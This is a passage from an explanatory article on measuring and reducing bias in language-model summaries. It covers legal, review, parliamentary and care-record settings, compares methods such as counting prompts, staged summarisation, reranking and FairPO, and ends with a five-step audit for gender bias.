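According to the paper's abstract, the selection of facts depended on the reader's role even when the prompt asked for balance. But only the judge's and prosecutor's prompts asked for impartiality or for facts on both sides. The attorneys' prompts asked for arguments that helped the client and rebuttals of the rest, so a model that wrote a one-sided summary was following instructions. Comparing prosecutors' summaries with judges' is therefore a fairer test. In a preliminary check, a model rated each summary's omissions from 0 (no bias) to 10, using a law blog's summary as the baseline. Judges' summaries scored 6.48 and prosecutors' scored 0.15 higher, a significant but small difference.

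It is also unclear whether the facts in the summaries were selected to suit their readers. Cho and colleagues calculated the share of favourable facts that a summary kept minus the share of unfavourable ones. On this measure, summaries for defence attorneys favoured the defendant by 0.012 or 0.041, depending on which model graded them. Summaries for no particular reader favoured the defendant more, by 0.047 and 0.048. All four figures are smaller than their standard deviations.

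Yet three annotators with Swiss legal training saw an obvious slant. In the five criminal cases they read, they rated all of o1's defence summaries as favourable to the defence, but fewer than a fifth of its prosecution summaries. Perhaps the slant was mostly in the arguments and their order, which a count of facts would not measure.

Instructions seem to work better when they give the model a definite task. People reason more accurately about "4 out of 8" than about abstract probabilities, and Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tried the same idea on models in *REFER*. They prompted the model to count the positive and negative reviews of a product, then write a summary that reflects the count. They used sets of eight reviews or 30 political tweets, some evenly split and some split 75 to 25.

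On the skewed reviews, adding the counting instruction to a "think step by step" prompt made summaries about 5% to 9% fairer in four of the five models. The gains on skewed tweets were smaller. Without the step-by-step instruction, the counting instruction made skewed summaries slightly less fair in most cases, and evenly split sets gained little or nothing. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, did worse on skewed reviews with the counting instruction than without it. In one published example, it skipped the counting and went straight to "this product has mixed reviews". Supplying the true counts worked best, so that is the better option when the opinions can be counted beforehand.

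### Changing how a model builds the summary

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* had more success when it split the job into stages. The model first summarises each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, so the speeches don't compete for space at this stage. It then merges the notes from all the speeches under each heading and writes the final summary from the merged notes. The table shows the effect on each model's scores, calculated from the study's coefficients.

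| Model | First speaker | Middle of the debate | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

Middle speakers gained in every model, but some of the evenness came from other speakers' losses. With Haiku, the first speaker lost 0.09 while the middle speaker gained only 0.03. The gaps between parties and between languages remained. The benefit of staging may also depend on sensible headings, since earlier work cited in the study found that staging helped with scientific papers and did harm elsewhere.

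Another approach is to write several summaries and keep the best. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 8B summarise what the political left or right thought about a topic, based on a handful of passages. It wrote nine versions, and a second model scored each for coverage (the share of the source's key points that it includes) and faithfulness (the share of its own key points that the source supports). They then went further and used the scores for preference training, with high-scoring summaries as the preferred examples. Human annotators checked the results:

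| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Key points omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, no selection | 0.347 | 0.642 | 3.1 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 0.673 | 2.9 |
| Preference training | 0.437 | 0.724 | 2.5 |

Having models debate or revise their own summaries helped less. Even the best method left out more key points than it included, though the summaries were very short. Reranking can't recover a fact that all nine versions omit, and it will pass over a fact that the scorer gives little weight.

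Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, built their training method, FairPO, around the balance of views. They first estimate how likely the summary is to cover each source document. For each view $k$, such as "positive review", $c_k$ is the average coverage of documents with that view minus the average for all documents. The unfairness of one summary is

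$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c_k|$$

where $K$ is the number of views. Suppose a product has four positive and four negative reviews, and the summary covers the positive ones with probability 0.6 and the negative ones with probability 0.4. The average is 0.5, so the two differences are +0.1 and −0.1 and the score is 0.1. If the next product's summary leans just as far the other way, it scores 0.1 too. A corpus-level score averages the differences across all summaries before dropping the signs, so here it would be zero.

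To create training examples, FairPO summarises a set of documents and finds the views that the summary covers most and least. It removes 10% of the documents that hold the most-covered view and summarises again, then does the same for the least-covered view. The fairest of the three summaries becomes the preferred example, and the least fair becomes the rejected one. FairPO gives extra weight to preferred summaries that favour a view recent summaries have covered too little.

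FairPO lowered Llama 3.1's summary-level score from 5.14 to 4.53 and its corpus-level score from 1.30 to 0.50, evidently in percentage points. Across the three models tested, summary-level scores fell by 12% to 21% and corpus-level scores by 62% to 73%. Most of the improvement therefore came from summaries no longer leaning the same way, while the typical summary stayed nearly as lopsided as before. People compared 30 pairs of review summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and those from ordinary preference training fairer in 9. Li and colleagues found no loss of quality, although they used a model to judge it.

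### What balanced opinions leave undone

These methods balance the opinions in a summary or the people who hold them, but none of them tests how the summary portrays a group. For example, a summary of a debate could give men and women equal space but report only the men's proposals and only the women's anecdotes.

Mrs Hale's record has one subject and no opposing sides, so FairPO would have nothing to balance. Treating good and bad news as the two sides would do harm, because a balanced summary might give the radio as much space as the falls.

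Matched records could fill this gap. A model would summarise the "Mrs Hale" and "Mr Hale" versions of a record several times, a checker would note which important facts each summary includes, and training would favour the summaries that include the most. Rewarding similarity alone would be a mistake, because a model could make the two summaries alike by leaving the falls out of both. Huang and colleagues' model did something similar when it wrote less about occupations. Reranking would be simpler and need no training. The model would write nine summaries of each record, and the system would keep the one that covers the most items on a fixed list of care needs and risks. None of these studies tried either idea.

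### An audit in five steps

A council could check its software for both biases with matched records and a modest amount of reading. It should repeat the whole check after any fix, because a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In Mekky and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the least skewed use of gendered words (0.012) but the most skewed set of invented people.

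1. Test the scorer on both versions of every record. If it shows a gap, replace it or treat any gap of that size in the summaries as noise.
2. Compare tone. Generate several summaries of each version, and report the difference in means, the Wasserstein distance and the distance between repeated runs.
3. Compare content. Count themes and individual words for men and for women, and resample whole records to estimate the uncertainty. Include a version with no stated gender as a control.
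4. Check omissions against the source. Before looking at any summaries, have care staff list the facts in each record that could change a decision, such as a fall or an infection. Record whether each summary mentions them, and report the share retained for each group. Count invented facts separately.
5. Have people read the pairs that differ most, alongside the original record, and some random pairs to show what is typical. Subbiah and colleagues found that summaries of life stories made events sound more positive than the people who had lived through them did. A reader can notice that only by reading both.
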